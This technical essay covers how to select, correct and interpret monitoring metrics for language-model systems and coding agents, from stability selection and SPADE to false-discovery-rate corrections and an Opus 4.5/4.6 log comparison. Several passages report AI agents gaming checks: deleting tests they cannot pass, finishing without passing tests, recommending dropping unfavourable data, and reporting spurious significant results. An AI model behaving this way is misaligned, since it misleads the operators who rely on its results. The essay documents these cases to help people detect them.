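Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, address the instability of the lasso by running it many times, each time on a random half of the data. They keep a metric if the lasso selects it in at least a share $\pi_{thr}$ of the runs. If each run selects $q$ of the $p$ candidates on average, the expected number of useless metrics kept, $E(V)$, satisfies

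$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi_{thr}-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 480 candidates, 10 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is $\frac{1}{0.8} \times \frac{100}{480} \approx 0.26$, or on average at most about one useless metric for every four times the full selection procedure is carried out.

The bound requires that the lasso do no worse than random guessing and that the useless metrics be interchangeable, so that all are equally likely to be selected. Template metrics are unlikely to meet the second condition because they come in families, such as the 24 variants of the token count. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, drop both assumptions by using the two halves of each split as a pair. Their bound instead covers the number of kept metrics that the original procedure would rarely select, some of which might still be useful.

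Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. They left six relevant-looking genes alone and shuffled the rest across samples, which destroyed any real link to the outcome. With its penalty set in the usual way, by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six unshuffled genes clearly above the shuffled ones, and a variant that also randomised the choice of variables ranked all six above them.

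However, stability selection can drop strong predictors that are near-duplicates, because the lasso splits its selections between them. Suppose the lasso selects tokens in 60% of the runs, minutes in the other 40% and syntax errors in 80%. With a threshold of 0.7, stability selection keeps syntax errors and drops both tokens and minutes, the two strongest predictors. Faletto and Bien call this vote splitting. In their simulation of 100 variables, ten were good proxies for one important hidden quantity, but the lasso selected many weaker variables more often than those proxies. They instead count how often the lasso selects any member of a cluster. In the example, the cluster of tokens and minutes would score 100%.

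### SPADE: covering known failures

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the coverage target to automatically written checks. This early system gets its candidates from the history of a prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model. Developers often add an instruction because they have seen the model get something wrong, so each revision is a clue to a failure. For example, a developer whose tool writes film recommendations might add a limit of 100 words, then a ban on mentioning the user's race. From each change, GPT-4 describes what to check, then writes a Python function that returns pass or fail. Some of these functions ask a language model a question.

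Many of the resulting checks are redundant or wrong. One lecture-summarising tool with 14 prompt versions had ten checks that assessed the lecture's central thesis. In an early public release, GPT-4 implemented a rule against unrelated ideas by searching the answer for phrases such as "unrelated", which would miss nearly every real violation.

SPADE then selects a set of checks $F'$ using outputs that the developer has labelled good or bad, and counts an output as failed if any check in the set fails it. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the set fails, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that it fails. The task is to

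$$\text{minimise } |F'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Coverage}(F') \ge \alpha, \quad \text{FFR}(F') \le \tau$$

This problem is computationally hard in general, but a standard integer programming solver took about a second or less to solve every case Shankar and colleagues tried.

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.25$, the program would keep only one of the four metrics in the table above, untested endings. This check catches 28 of the 40 bad sessions (70%) and wrongly flags 32 of the 160 good ones (20%). Because it already meets the target, the program would drop the check for deleted tests, even though that check never flags a good session.

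A second version of SPADE tries to avoid this by minimising $|F'| + |G|$, where $F'$ is the set of kept checks and $G$ is the set of dropped checks that could catch something the kept ones can't. Keeping the check for deleted tests then makes the sum no larger than dropping it would. GPT-4 decides which checks make others unnecessary, and 82% of the pairs it named were correct.

Shankar and colleagues ran both versions on nine tools built by users of LangChain, a company that makes software for building applications on language models. They compared both versions with a baseline that kept every check whose own false failure rate was at most 25%. The totals and averages across the nine tools are as follows.

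| Selection rule | Checks kept (of 416) | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each check judged alone | 235 | 99.7% | 32% |
| Smallest set that meets the targets | 18 | 75% | 12% |
| Smallest set, counting lost checks | 168 | 93% | 10% |

The baseline shows why checks can't be judged one at a time. For a tool that suggests outfits, it kept 67 checks that were each acceptable but together failed 88% of the good outputs. The two versions of SPADE in the other rows started from the same 106 candidates for that tool, but because their objectives differ, one kept three checks and the other kept 40.

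These figures are probably optimistic, because the checks were chosen and scored on the same labelled outputs. Each tool had only about 75 of these outputs, and ChatGPT had written the inputs for six of the tools. For a tool that writes customer emails, a single check for whether the email encouraged the reader to get in touch caught all 55 bad outputs, probably because the examples contained too few kinds of failure.

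SPADE's checks judge single outputs, but an operator can turn a check into a candidate metric by charting the share of outputs that fail it. False failures then matter less, because a steady rate of 10% only raises the baseline. But if the rate varies by type of task, a change in the mix of tasks can look like deterioration.

### AutoMetrics: predicting human ratings

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled quality as the target. It needs about 80 human ratings, which can be as simple as a thumbs up or down, and works in four steps.

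1. Generate. A language model compares highly rated outputs with poorly rated ones and proposes criteria. By default this gives 17 metrics, each scored by a language model acting as judge. Ten use a single criterion, five use a detailed scoring guide, one uses rated examples and one uses an automatically improved prompt.
2. Retrieve. The system adds a bank of 48 published metrics, each with a written description. A search tool and then a language model narrow the pool to the 30 that best suit the task.
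3. Regress. The system scores the rated outputs on all 30, fits PLS, keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits PLS again on those. It then removes any generated metric with a negative weight, because a generated metric should rise with quality.
4. Report. The user gets the metrics, their weights and their correlation with the ratings.

Ryan and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well metrics agreed with people on new outputs. $\tau$ is the share of output pairs that the metric and the person rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that they agree on the order of 70% of pairs.

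The five baselines were the best single metric from the bank, MetaMetrics (a regression over published metrics), a small model fine-tuned on the ratings, a single judge given the original rating instructions, and DnA-Eval, in which a language model picks three criteria and their weights. The table compares AutoMetrics with whichever baseline did best when the judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model. The last column shows AutoMetrics results with a different judge.

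| Task and human label | AutoMetrics | Best baseline | AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences, scored 1–100 | 0.316 | 0.294 (single judge) | 0.321 |
| Chatbot answers, helpfulness 1–5 | 0.342 | 0.334 (single judge) | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions, thumbs up or down | 0.382 | 0.272 (single judge) | 0.334 |
| Code suggestions, accepted or rejected | 0.145 | 0.138 (best existing metric) | 0.160 |
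| Travel plans, rated 1–5 | 0.365 | 0.353 (DnA-Eval) | −0.034 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics came first on all five tasks, but its lead was large only on product descriptions. Its correlation was weak for code suggestions, the task closest to the coding agent. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics was no better than chance on travel plans, with a correlation of −0.034 (95% interval ±0.17). There were only 72 travel plans, 37 of them used for training.

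By default, the system ignores the bank of published metrics when it has fewer than 80 ratings. This threshold comes from an experiment on the three larger datasets, in which performance levelled off at about 80 ratings. With fewer ratings, adding the bank could make results worse. On the travel plans, generated metrics alone gave a correlation of 0.433 on development data, and adding the bank lowered it to 0.329. Ryan and colleagues attribute the drop to chance correlations, which are likely when there are nearly as many metrics as ratings.

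The regression does little to remove redundant metrics. The first PLS step amounts to ranking metrics by correlation, so near-duplicates can fill the list. For travel plans, the top two of the five metrics were "Cultural and Local Integration" and "Cultural and Local Experiences".

Ryan and colleagues warn that domain experts need to remove spurious metrics that the automatic filter misses. The filter checks only the sign of each metric's weight, so a metric that rises with the ratings by chance will pass. Their top travel metric is a likely example. Its scoring guide illustrates the best score with snow monkeys, KFC at Christmas and winter lights in Sapporo, which presumably came from one or two trips to Japan in the training data. A judge that took these examples literally would mark down a good plan for Hawaii.

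In another test, the ratings came from 200 runs of an airline assistant on only 25 different tasks. The filter removed two of the five metrics, and the researchers caution that metrics built from so few tasks will probably pick up quirks of those tasks. The variety of the rated sessions therefore matters as much as their number.

Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one judge model did worse when another model ran them. If an operator upgrades the judge, the signal may therefore change even though the monitored system has not, so the operator should refit the metrics and measure a new baseline.

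### What makes a signal interpretable

A signal is interpretable if the person who receives the alarm can state what it counts, which direction is worse and what to check next. Tokens per session is familiar and easy to count, but it doesn't meet this definition because it can rise for good or bad reasons. The same is true of files read per edit.

Untested endings are easier to interpret. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) calls this metric "unverified termination" and defines it as a run that changed files in the repository without a passing formal test afterwards. More of these runs is usually worse. The operator should then open some of the flagged sessions to see whether the tests failed, never ran or didn't exist. Sessions that only change documentation need no test, so the operator should leave them out or chart them separately.

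A signal is clearest when fixed rules determine what it counts. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) converts the logs of coding agents into 13 types of event, such as a clean edit, an edit followed by a syntax error and a test run that fails. Anyone can recount these events from the log and get the same answer, which is not guaranteed when a language model labels them.

It is often not obvious whether a rise in a metric is good or bad. *Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that sometimes answers "insufficient evidence". Whether that answer is a success or a failure depends on what the system is for, and so does whether a rising rate should trigger an alarm. When there are labels, a regression can show which direction is bad. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) uses a language-model system called AutoTraceGT to write a codebook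 of behaviours found in agents' traces, then fits a regression in which a positive coefficient marks a behaviour associated with failure. In one set of web-browsing tasks, clicking on visible buttons was not predictive in itself, though one might have expected it to be.

The sign of a metric's fitted weight can also contradict its name. For simplified sentences, AutoMetrics gave a weight of −1.6 to ParaScoreFree, a published measure of paraphrase quality, so better paraphrasing lowered an output's score. This may be sensible, since a good simplification may drop details that a good paraphrase would keep. But an operator who can't explain the sign should not put the metric on a dashboard.

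### Entropy Sentinel: a signal that is hard to read

The argument against insisting on interpretability is that an opaque signal might track quality better or more cheaply. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, test one that uses only the probabilities a language model assigns to its next token. At each step $t$ of an answer, they take the 20 most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_i$, and compute

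$$\tilde{H}^{(t)} = -\sum_{i \in \text{top 20}} p_i^{(t)} \log p_i^{(t)}$$

This entropy is near 0 when the model is almost certain of the next token and about 3 when all 20 are equally likely. The researchers summarise the sequence of entropies and token probabilities for each answer in 17 numbers, such as the maximum, the 10th percentile and the skewness. They train a classifier on labelled answers to turn these numbers into an estimate of quality $\hat{P}(x)$, then average the estimates over a slice $D$ with answers $X_D$:

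$$\hat{A}(D) = \frac{1}{|X_D|}\sum_{x \in X_D} \hat{P}(x)$$

They used all 17 numbers because no single one was reliably best. For the model Phi-3.5-mini, low percentiles best separated right from wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark, and total entropy was best on two others.

They tested the method on nine open models in two settings. In the first, they used ten of the 17 numbers, trained the classifier on answers to two mathematics benchmarks, one easy and one very hard, and estimated each model's accuracy on eight other science and mathematics benchmarks. In the second, they used real user requests in 11 categories, such as creative writing, with a language-model judge's score as the label. They trained on ten categories and estimated the score for the eleventh, repeating this for each category. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual results.

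| Model | Accuracy on unseen benchmarks | Judge's score on unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.98 | −0.22 |

On questions with a right answer, the method worked for most models, with an average error of 3 to 15 percentage points. On open-ended requests, it worked for only four of the nine. For the other five, the confidence intervals included zero, although they were wide because there were only 11 categories. The results on questions with a right answer did not predict these failures, since Ministral 3 3B did as well as Llama there. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro can't explain the difference, and they advise checking the method on the specific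 model and traffic before using it. The four successes do seem real, because answer length alone predicted the judge's scores much less well than the method did for all four models.

On the benchmarks, a simpler method that put a single threshold on the maximum entropy also had a lower median error than the opaque classifier, 8 points compared with 13. The simpler method needs right-or-wrong labels, so it could not replace the classifier in the test with judge scores.

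A lower estimate from Entropy Sentinel is worse, but it doesn't tell the operator what to check next. The estimates are much better for whole slices than for single answers, so the operator can't rely on them to find the bad sessions. The entropies also change with the temperature setting, the instructions and the output format, even when the model's ability doesn't, and the researchers recommend retraining after any such change. But a new prompt or server setting is often what makes a deployed system deteriorate. An operator could sensibly use the method to decide which slices people should review, then use readable signals to find out what went wrong in them.

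### Choosing metrics from the top down

All the methods so far start from data, while a rival approach, capability-based monitoring, starts from what the system is supposed to do. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose it for hospitals in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. They list the capabilities that hospital tasks draw on, such as summarising, extracting information, translating and answering clinical questions. For each one they choose dimensions to monitor, including accuracy, style, fairness across groups of patients and how much users edit the output. All tasks that use the same model for the same capability share one set of metrics.

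They mainly argue that pooling tasks can reveal a fault too rare to show in any one of them. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, document visits and write discharge instructions, and the model leaves out information when the input is too long. Suppose each task produces 1,000 outputs a month, and the number flagged as incomplete rises from 10 to 18 in each. The p-value is about 0.13 for a single task but about 0.008 for the three together, where flags rise from 30 to 54.

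Pooling hides faults that affect only one task. If flags rose from 10 to 25 for discharge instructions and stayed at 10 for each of the other two tasks, the p-value would be about 0.01 for discharge instructions and 0.08 for the pool. An operator should therefore track a few tasks separately alongside the pooled metric. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses need their own monitoring, that their lists are incomplete, and that many of the measures still need human review. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial.

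Litmus, which Gupta and colleagues built at the accounting firm PwC, automates a version of the top-down approach. It reads a system's source code, identifies the components and how each could fail, and asks the developers about anything the code doesn't make clear, such as whether "insufficient evidence" counts as a success. Without using labels, it then proposes 12 to 14 metrics for the whole system, each tied to a component.

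Gupta and colleagues compared Litmus with AutoMetrics on three systems by measuring the rank correlation between each method's scores and separate quality labels. They also had a language model judge what share of a fixed list of possible failures each set of metrics covered.

| System | Correlation: Litmus | Correlation: AutoMetrics | Failures addressed: Litmus | Failures addressed: AutoMetrics |
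|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting accounts into categories | 0.53 | 0.45 | 80% | 30% |
| Answering scientific questions | 0.72 | 0.47 | 100% | 67% |
| Rating audit risks | 0.39 | 0.36 | 83% | 83% |

Litmus led or tied on every system, which suggests that knowing how a system works can make up for having no labels. The evidence is modest, though. Gupta and colleagues call the result for scientific questions decisive, but it rests on 58 answers, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.43 to 0.93 for Litmus, 0.24 to 0.63 for AutoMetrics). For the other two systems, a language model produced the quality labels. AutoMetrics was also at a disadvantage because its training data came from different clients or questions.

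Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoLibra* for building metrics from people's comments, because expert-designed metrics take a lot of labour and it is easier to comment on what an agent did than to invent a metric. Their system collects one free-form comment on each of about 100 agent runs, splits the comments into separate points and has a language model group these into metrics. It generates many sets of metrics of different sizes and scores each set on coverage and redundancy. Coverage is the share of the points people raised that the metrics also detect, and redundancy is the share of what the metrics detect that nobody raised. The system then picks the least redundant set among those within one percentage point of the best coverage.

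Coverage stopped improving at six to ten metrics, depending on the type of agent. The best sets covered 88% of the points raised in comments on two groups of web-browsing agents, but only 60% for agents in social role-play. Coverage was less than five percentage points lower on held-out comments. Experts had overlooked some of these metrics. For most of the agents, however, the researchers wrote the comments themselves.

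Zhu and colleagues' redundancy measure suits an agent whose faults people notice but works poorly for silent failures. It counts a metric as redundant if the metric detects something no user complained about, even though such a metric may be the most valuable one an operator has.

The top-down approach makes most sense for a new system, because it needs no past failures to learn from and sets the direction of each metric in advance. However, it depends on someone foreseeing the failure. Few designers would expect an agent to delete the tests it can't pass, but an engineer who reads 200 sessions might well find one that does.

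An operator can combine the two approaches. For the coding agent, the capabilities might be finding the right code, changing it correctly, testing the change and following instructions. For each capability, the operator ranks the candidates against the labels, removes near-duplicates and keeps one or two that pass the three tests of interpretability, which gives four to eight signals. If no candidate for a capability predicts anything, the log is probably missing relevant information. For instance, the coding agent's log records that a test ran but not whether the agent had edited that test first, so the operator would need to start recording those edits.

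## Multiple comparisons during selection

When an operator ranks candidate metrics against labels, one always comes first, even if none is any good. Suppose none of the coding agent's 480 template metrics were related to quality. Testing each at the usual 0.05 level would still produce 480 × 0.05 = 24 significant results on average. With 200 labelled sessions, the largest of 480 independent correlations would typically be about 0.23, with a p-value near 0.001, and an operator who saw only that metric would think it was good.

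The 0.05 level limits the risk of a false finding for one test chosen in advance, and each further test adds to that risk. For $m$ independent tests of useless metrics, the probability of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^m$, which is 40% for ten tests and over 99% for a hundred. Overlap between metrics doesn't change the average of 24 false findings, but it makes them occur in clusters. If token counts happen to be high in one period, most of the 24 variants of the token count will look significant together.

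### Two error rates

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, distinguish two ways of counting the damage. Let $R$ be the number of metrics the operator declares to be findings and $V$ the number of those that are false. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false finding in the whole set, or "family", of tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of findings that are false:

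$$\text{FWER} = \Pr(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{R}\right]$$

where $V/R$ counts as 0 if there are no findings. If an operator reports 20 changed metrics and one is false, the FWER treats the whole report as a failure, while the FDR treats it as 5% wrong. When no metric has really changed, every finding is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the FDR is equal or lower, so any method that controls the FWER also controls the FDR.

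Whether to control the family-wise error rate (FWER) or the false discovery rate (FDR) depends on how much harm a false finding does. *You've Changed* (2025) describes how to detect that a vendor has changed the language model behind a hosted service, by comparing many features of its text before and after. The test concludes that the model has changed if even one feature differs significantly. One false finding is enough to make that conclusion wrong, so the FWER is the right rate to control. An operator listing metrics to investigate can tolerate some false findings, because one false lead among ten wastes an afternoon. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend the FDR for this kind of screening, where the aim is to find as many candidates as possible without sending too many false ones to the confirmation stage.

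### Three corrections on ten p-values

Suppose an operator tests ten metrics and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Six are below the uncorrected limit of 0.05. The table gives the limit at each rank under three corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
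| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10 = 0.005, and keeps the two metrics with p-values below that. It controls the FWER because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances, and ten chances of at most 0.005 add up to at most 0.05. This holds whether or not the metrics are independent.

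The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a chosen rate $q$. With $p_{(i)}$ for the $i$-th smallest p-value, it finds

$$k = \max\left\{i : p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q\right\}$$

and keeps the first $k$ metrics. In the table, rank 5 is the last to meet its limit, so the procedure keeps five. What matters is the last rank that passes. If the fourth p-value were 0.022, it would miss its own limit of 0.020, but the procedure would keep it anyway because the fifth still passes.

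The limits rise with rank because the number of useless metrics allowed, on average, is 5% of the number kept. If the operator keeps the five metrics with p-values up to 0.024, at most 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 useless metrics should get through on average, or 4.8% of the five. Raising the cut-off to 0.04 would keep six metrics and let in up to 0.4 useless ones on average, or 6.7%, which is above the 5% allowed.

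Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to tests with a certain kind of positive dependence, such as one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics that never correlate negatively. Template metrics can easily break that condition, since the share of test runs that pass falls as the number that fail rises. For such cases, they proved that the procedure still works under any dependence if the operator replaces $q$ with

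$$\frac{q}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} 1/i}$$

For ten tests the sum is 2.93, so the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction lowers $q$ from 0.05 to 0.017 and keeps only the first metric. For 480 tests the sum is 6.75. Bonferroni is stricter at larger rank numbers but looser at rank 1, so it can keep more metrics when the list is short and few effects are real, as it does here.

The choice of correction can change an important conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons of patient outcomes from a trial of two heart attack treatments. The trial's investigators had reported that one treatment substantially lowered deaths in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095. Under Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033 for 15 tests, three other findings are significant but this one is not. It is significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg limit, which is 0.013 for the fourth-smallest p-value.

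### FRESH: correction inside the selection

In *Distributed and parallel time series feature extraction for industrial big data applications*, Christ, Kempa-Liehr and Feindt (2016) built such a correction into automatic metric selection. They developed their three-step method, FRESH, for industrial sensors and released it in the Python library tsfresh.

1. Compute a large set of features from each time series, such as the maximum, the mean and the number of peaks.
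2. Run one test per feature against the target. If the feature and the target are both yes-or-no, use Fisher's exact test. If only one of them is, use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions. If neither is, use Kendall's rank test.
3. Apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to all the p-values and keep the features that pass.

For the coding agent with good-or-bad labels, Fisher's test would apply to "deleted a test" and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to tokens per session. None of the tests requires the metric to follow a bell curve, so they suit token counts, where a few sessions use far more tokens than the rest.

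On 31 public datasets, with $q$ at 10%, FRESH cut 161 features to about 40, and the average accuracy of five standard classifiers rose from 0.752 to 0.838. On data from a steel billet production line, it cut 3,246 features to about 309, but accuracy rose only from 0.520 to 0.546, where guessing gives 0.5. These gains are somewhat overstated because Christ and colleagues selected features using the labels of all the samples, including the third on which they later measured accuracy. This gave the filtered features an advantage over the unfiltered set.

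The formula in the 2016 paper also differs from the one that Benjamini and Yekutieli proved. At rank $i$, it sums the fractions $1/1 + 1/2 + \dots$ only up to $i$ instead of $m$, which makes it more lenient. On the ten p-values above, it would keep two metrics instead of one. The early tsfresh code, in Christ (2016), *Source code for tsfresh.feature_selection.feature_selector*, did the same, although it includes a comment that features are never independent, with the mean and the median as an example. Version 0.14.0 of tsfresh replaced this code with the version in the statistics package statsmodels and listed this as a breaking change. The tsfresh page *Feature filtering* now names statsmodels as the source. An operator who upgraded the library could therefore have got a different list of metrics from the same data.

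FRESH tests each feature separately, so it keeps near-duplicates. To reduce these, Christ and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the features that pass, replacing them with a few weighted mixtures. On the public datasets, this left about eight mixtures and raised accuracy to 0.877, but a mixture of 40 features fails the interpretability test for a monitoring signal. Filtering isn't necessarily best for prediction. *Bake off redux* (2023), a review of time-series classifiers, reports that the full tsfresh set of nearly 800 features, with no filtering and a different classifier, was the most effective combination in a comparison of such pipelines. An operator needs the filter mainly because a person can't watch 800 charts. FRESH also limits only the share of irrelevant features among those it keeps, not the number of useful ones it discards.

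### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

*Opus 4.5 → 4.6* (Christie, 2026), a developer's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude model, applied these corrections to coding-agent logs on a larger scale. The logs recorded one person's work in Claude Code between December 2025 and February 2026. They held 2,837 tasks from 518 sessions, 1,900 on Opus 4.5 and 937 on Opus 4.6. Scripts computed token counts, tool calls and edits, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, read the transcripts and judged how each task had gone. Christie tested 38 measures on all tasks together, then retested most of them within subsets grouped by difficulty, type of task and amount of rework, for a total of 529 tests.

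If the two models had not differed, about 26 of the 529 tests would have had p-values below 0.05. After Bonferroni correction, 141 tests remained significant, including 21 of the 38 overall tests. With control of the false discovery rate (FDR), 234 remained significant. Chance alone is a very poor explanation for the 141 significant results after Bonferroni correction, at least if the individual p-values are sound.

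Christie's methodology gives the Bonferroni limit as 0.0000945, which is 0.05/529, so the family includes every test, even those on slices. The headlines and main test tables give raw p-values, while separate columns headed "padj" give adjusted values that readers can compare directly with 0.05. For the alignment score, Haiku's rating from 1 to 5 of how well the work matched what the user wanted, the raw p-value is 0.000714 and the adjusted one is 0.0022. A Bonferroni adjustment would multiply the raw value by 529 and give 0.38, so the adjustment must be for the false discovery rate. The adjusted value matches the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure over 529 tests, with this test ranked about 172nd by p-value.

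Christie's summary wrongly counts the alignment score among the 21 overall Bonferroni survivors. Its p-value of 0.000714 is more than seven times the limit, and Christie's ranked table correctly marks it as passing only FDR control. The table has 21 Bonferroni survivors without it. Christie also mentions a limit of 0.0045 for a family of just 11 quality tests. The alignment score would pass that limit, though Christie lists it there among the tests that fail. Whether the improvement survives correction on the same data therefore depends on which tests belong to the family, and an operator should decide that before looking at the results.

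| Measure, all tasks | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Passes Bonferroni over 529 tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks using extended thinking | 75% | 59% | Yes |
| Output tokens per task | 933 | 2,293 | Yes |
| Tool calls per task | 8.9 | 12.9 | Yes |
| Tasks completed | 38.9% | 60.9% | Yes |
| Tasks failed | 12.0% | 5.4% | Yes |
| "Good execution" rate | 31.5% | 22.3% | Yes |
| Alignment score (1 to 5) | 3.03 | 3.19 | No, FDR only |
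| Edits that rewrite the model's own earlier edits | 18.2% | 11.6% | No, nor FDR |
| Cost per task | $2.44 | $2.56 | No, nor FDR |

Christie notes that most of the tests that survived Bonferroni correction measure how the model works, not whether it succeeds. In Christie's grouping by theme, 15 of 28 tests of thinking survived, as did more than half of the tests of cost, but only 22 of 126 tests of quality. One reason is that logs record tokens, tool calls and thinking exactly for every task, whereas Haiku judges success, which adds noise and makes real differences harder to detect. Another is that a single difference in habits shows up in many overlapping measures. For example, ten of the 141 survivors measure whether the model used extended thinking, one overall and nine in slices of the same tasks. The 141 survivors therefore represent far fewer separate discoveries.

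The quality measures that remained significant after Bonferroni correction also conflict. Opus 4.6 completed more tasks and failed fewer, but its "good execution" rate fell by nine points, with a p-value just as small. Someone could therefore cite a significant result to argue either that the new model was better or that it was worse.

Surviving correction also does not mean that the effect is large. Task duration passed Bonferroni with a standardised effect of roughly zero, which Christie attributes to sample size. The median task still took longer on Opus 4.6 than on Opus 4.5, at 62 seconds against 42. The standardised effect compares means, which a few tasks lasting over an hour can dominate.

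### Searches that nobody counted

Every correction depends on the number of tests, and that count is often too low. Christie's count of 529 covers the final analysis, but Christie describes the work as iterative and says that some early findings changed or reversed. The count leaves out two earlier approaches, including a detector of user dissatisfaction that Christie dropped after an audit found that most of the cases it flagged were false. Christie discloses this and was right to drop the detector, but no formula can include tests that someone ran on an earlier version and then forgot.

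Agents make such searches easy. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes people using an agent to analyse A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product. Some people asked the agent whether the result was significant in any seven-day period, or asked it for a valid reason to drop an inconvenient date. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing unfavourable days. The company now audits finished sessions for this.

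AI agents can also produce biased results without being asked to. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, compared with 5% for a valid test. They sometimes corrected for multiple comparisons, but this didn't help because they had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data. For example, an agent might look at 40 metrics, settle on interruptions, test five versions of that metric and then divide 0.05 by only five.

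Gunsilius and colleagues' remedy uses the fact that one can rerun an agent, which isn't possible with a human analyst's first look at the data. They replay it on many random subsamples and compare how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks good with how often it picks it overall:

$$\lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{selected} \mid \text{p-value at least as small as reported})}{\Pr(\text{selected})}$$

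By Bayes' rule, the reported p-value is too small by this factor, $\lambda$. Suppose an agent reports that interruptions rose with $p = 0.01$. If it picks interruptions in 60% of the subsamples where they look that bad but in only 15% of all subsamples, then $\lambda = 0.60/0.15 = 4$ and the corrected p-value is 0.04. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. It requires many reruns of the agent and covers only the agent's own search. If the operator rewrites the prompt after seeing a disappointing answer, replaying the agent won't reveal that change.

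The evidence on how much agents skew results is mixed. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to pick whichever defensible approach gave the result closest to a given hypothesis. The estimates barely changed, but one agent switched to concluding that the hypothesis was supported, partly because it chose a looser rule for what counted as support. Correcting p-values doesn't address that, so an operator should also write down in advance what result would count as a decline.

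### Tasks from the same session

Corrections for multiple comparisons assume that each p-value is valid, so if the p-values are too small, the corrected results will be wrong too. Christie's p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat the 2,837 tasks as independent. The tasks came from only 518 sessions, and those in the same session share a project, a codebase and the user's mood.

The usual measure of the problem is the design effect, $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the number of tasks per session and $\rho$ is the correlation between tasks in the same session. Christie's sessions averaged 5.5 tasks. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1.9, so the 2,837 tasks would carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. A test at the 0.05 level that ignored this correlation would give a false positive about 15% of the time. The false positive rate grows by a much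 larger factor at stricter limits. At Christie's limit of 0.0000945, the true rate would be about 0.0046, and the expected number of false findings among 529 tests would be 2.4, whereas the Bonferroni correction is meant to keep it to at most 0.05.

The simplest fix is to average each metric within a session and run the test on those averages. Another is to use a statistical model with a separate term for each group of related observations. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses the second approach to compare six language models on the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects, and concludes that an analysis has to account for both the grouping of questions and the number of comparisons before it can support claims about which model ranks higher. Neither fix would make Christie's comparison fully reliable, because the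 Opus 4.6 tasks were harder on average and all fell within 13 days, so anything unusual in that period could affect every Opus 4.6 session.

### Inflated effects

Even when a selected metric detects a real change, it will usually overstate the size of that change. With 2,000 sessions in each period and a baseline of 10%, the interruption rate from earlier has to show a rise of about 4 points to pass a Bonferroni correction for 480 candidates. If the true rise is 2 points, the metric will pass only when chance makes the observed rise at least double the true one. Without the correction, an observed rise of about 1.9 points is enough, so correcting makes the exaggeration worse.

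As a result, an operator might see a 4-point rise, change a prompt, and see a 2-point rise a week later. The prompt change would seem to have halved the problem, though it may have done nothing.

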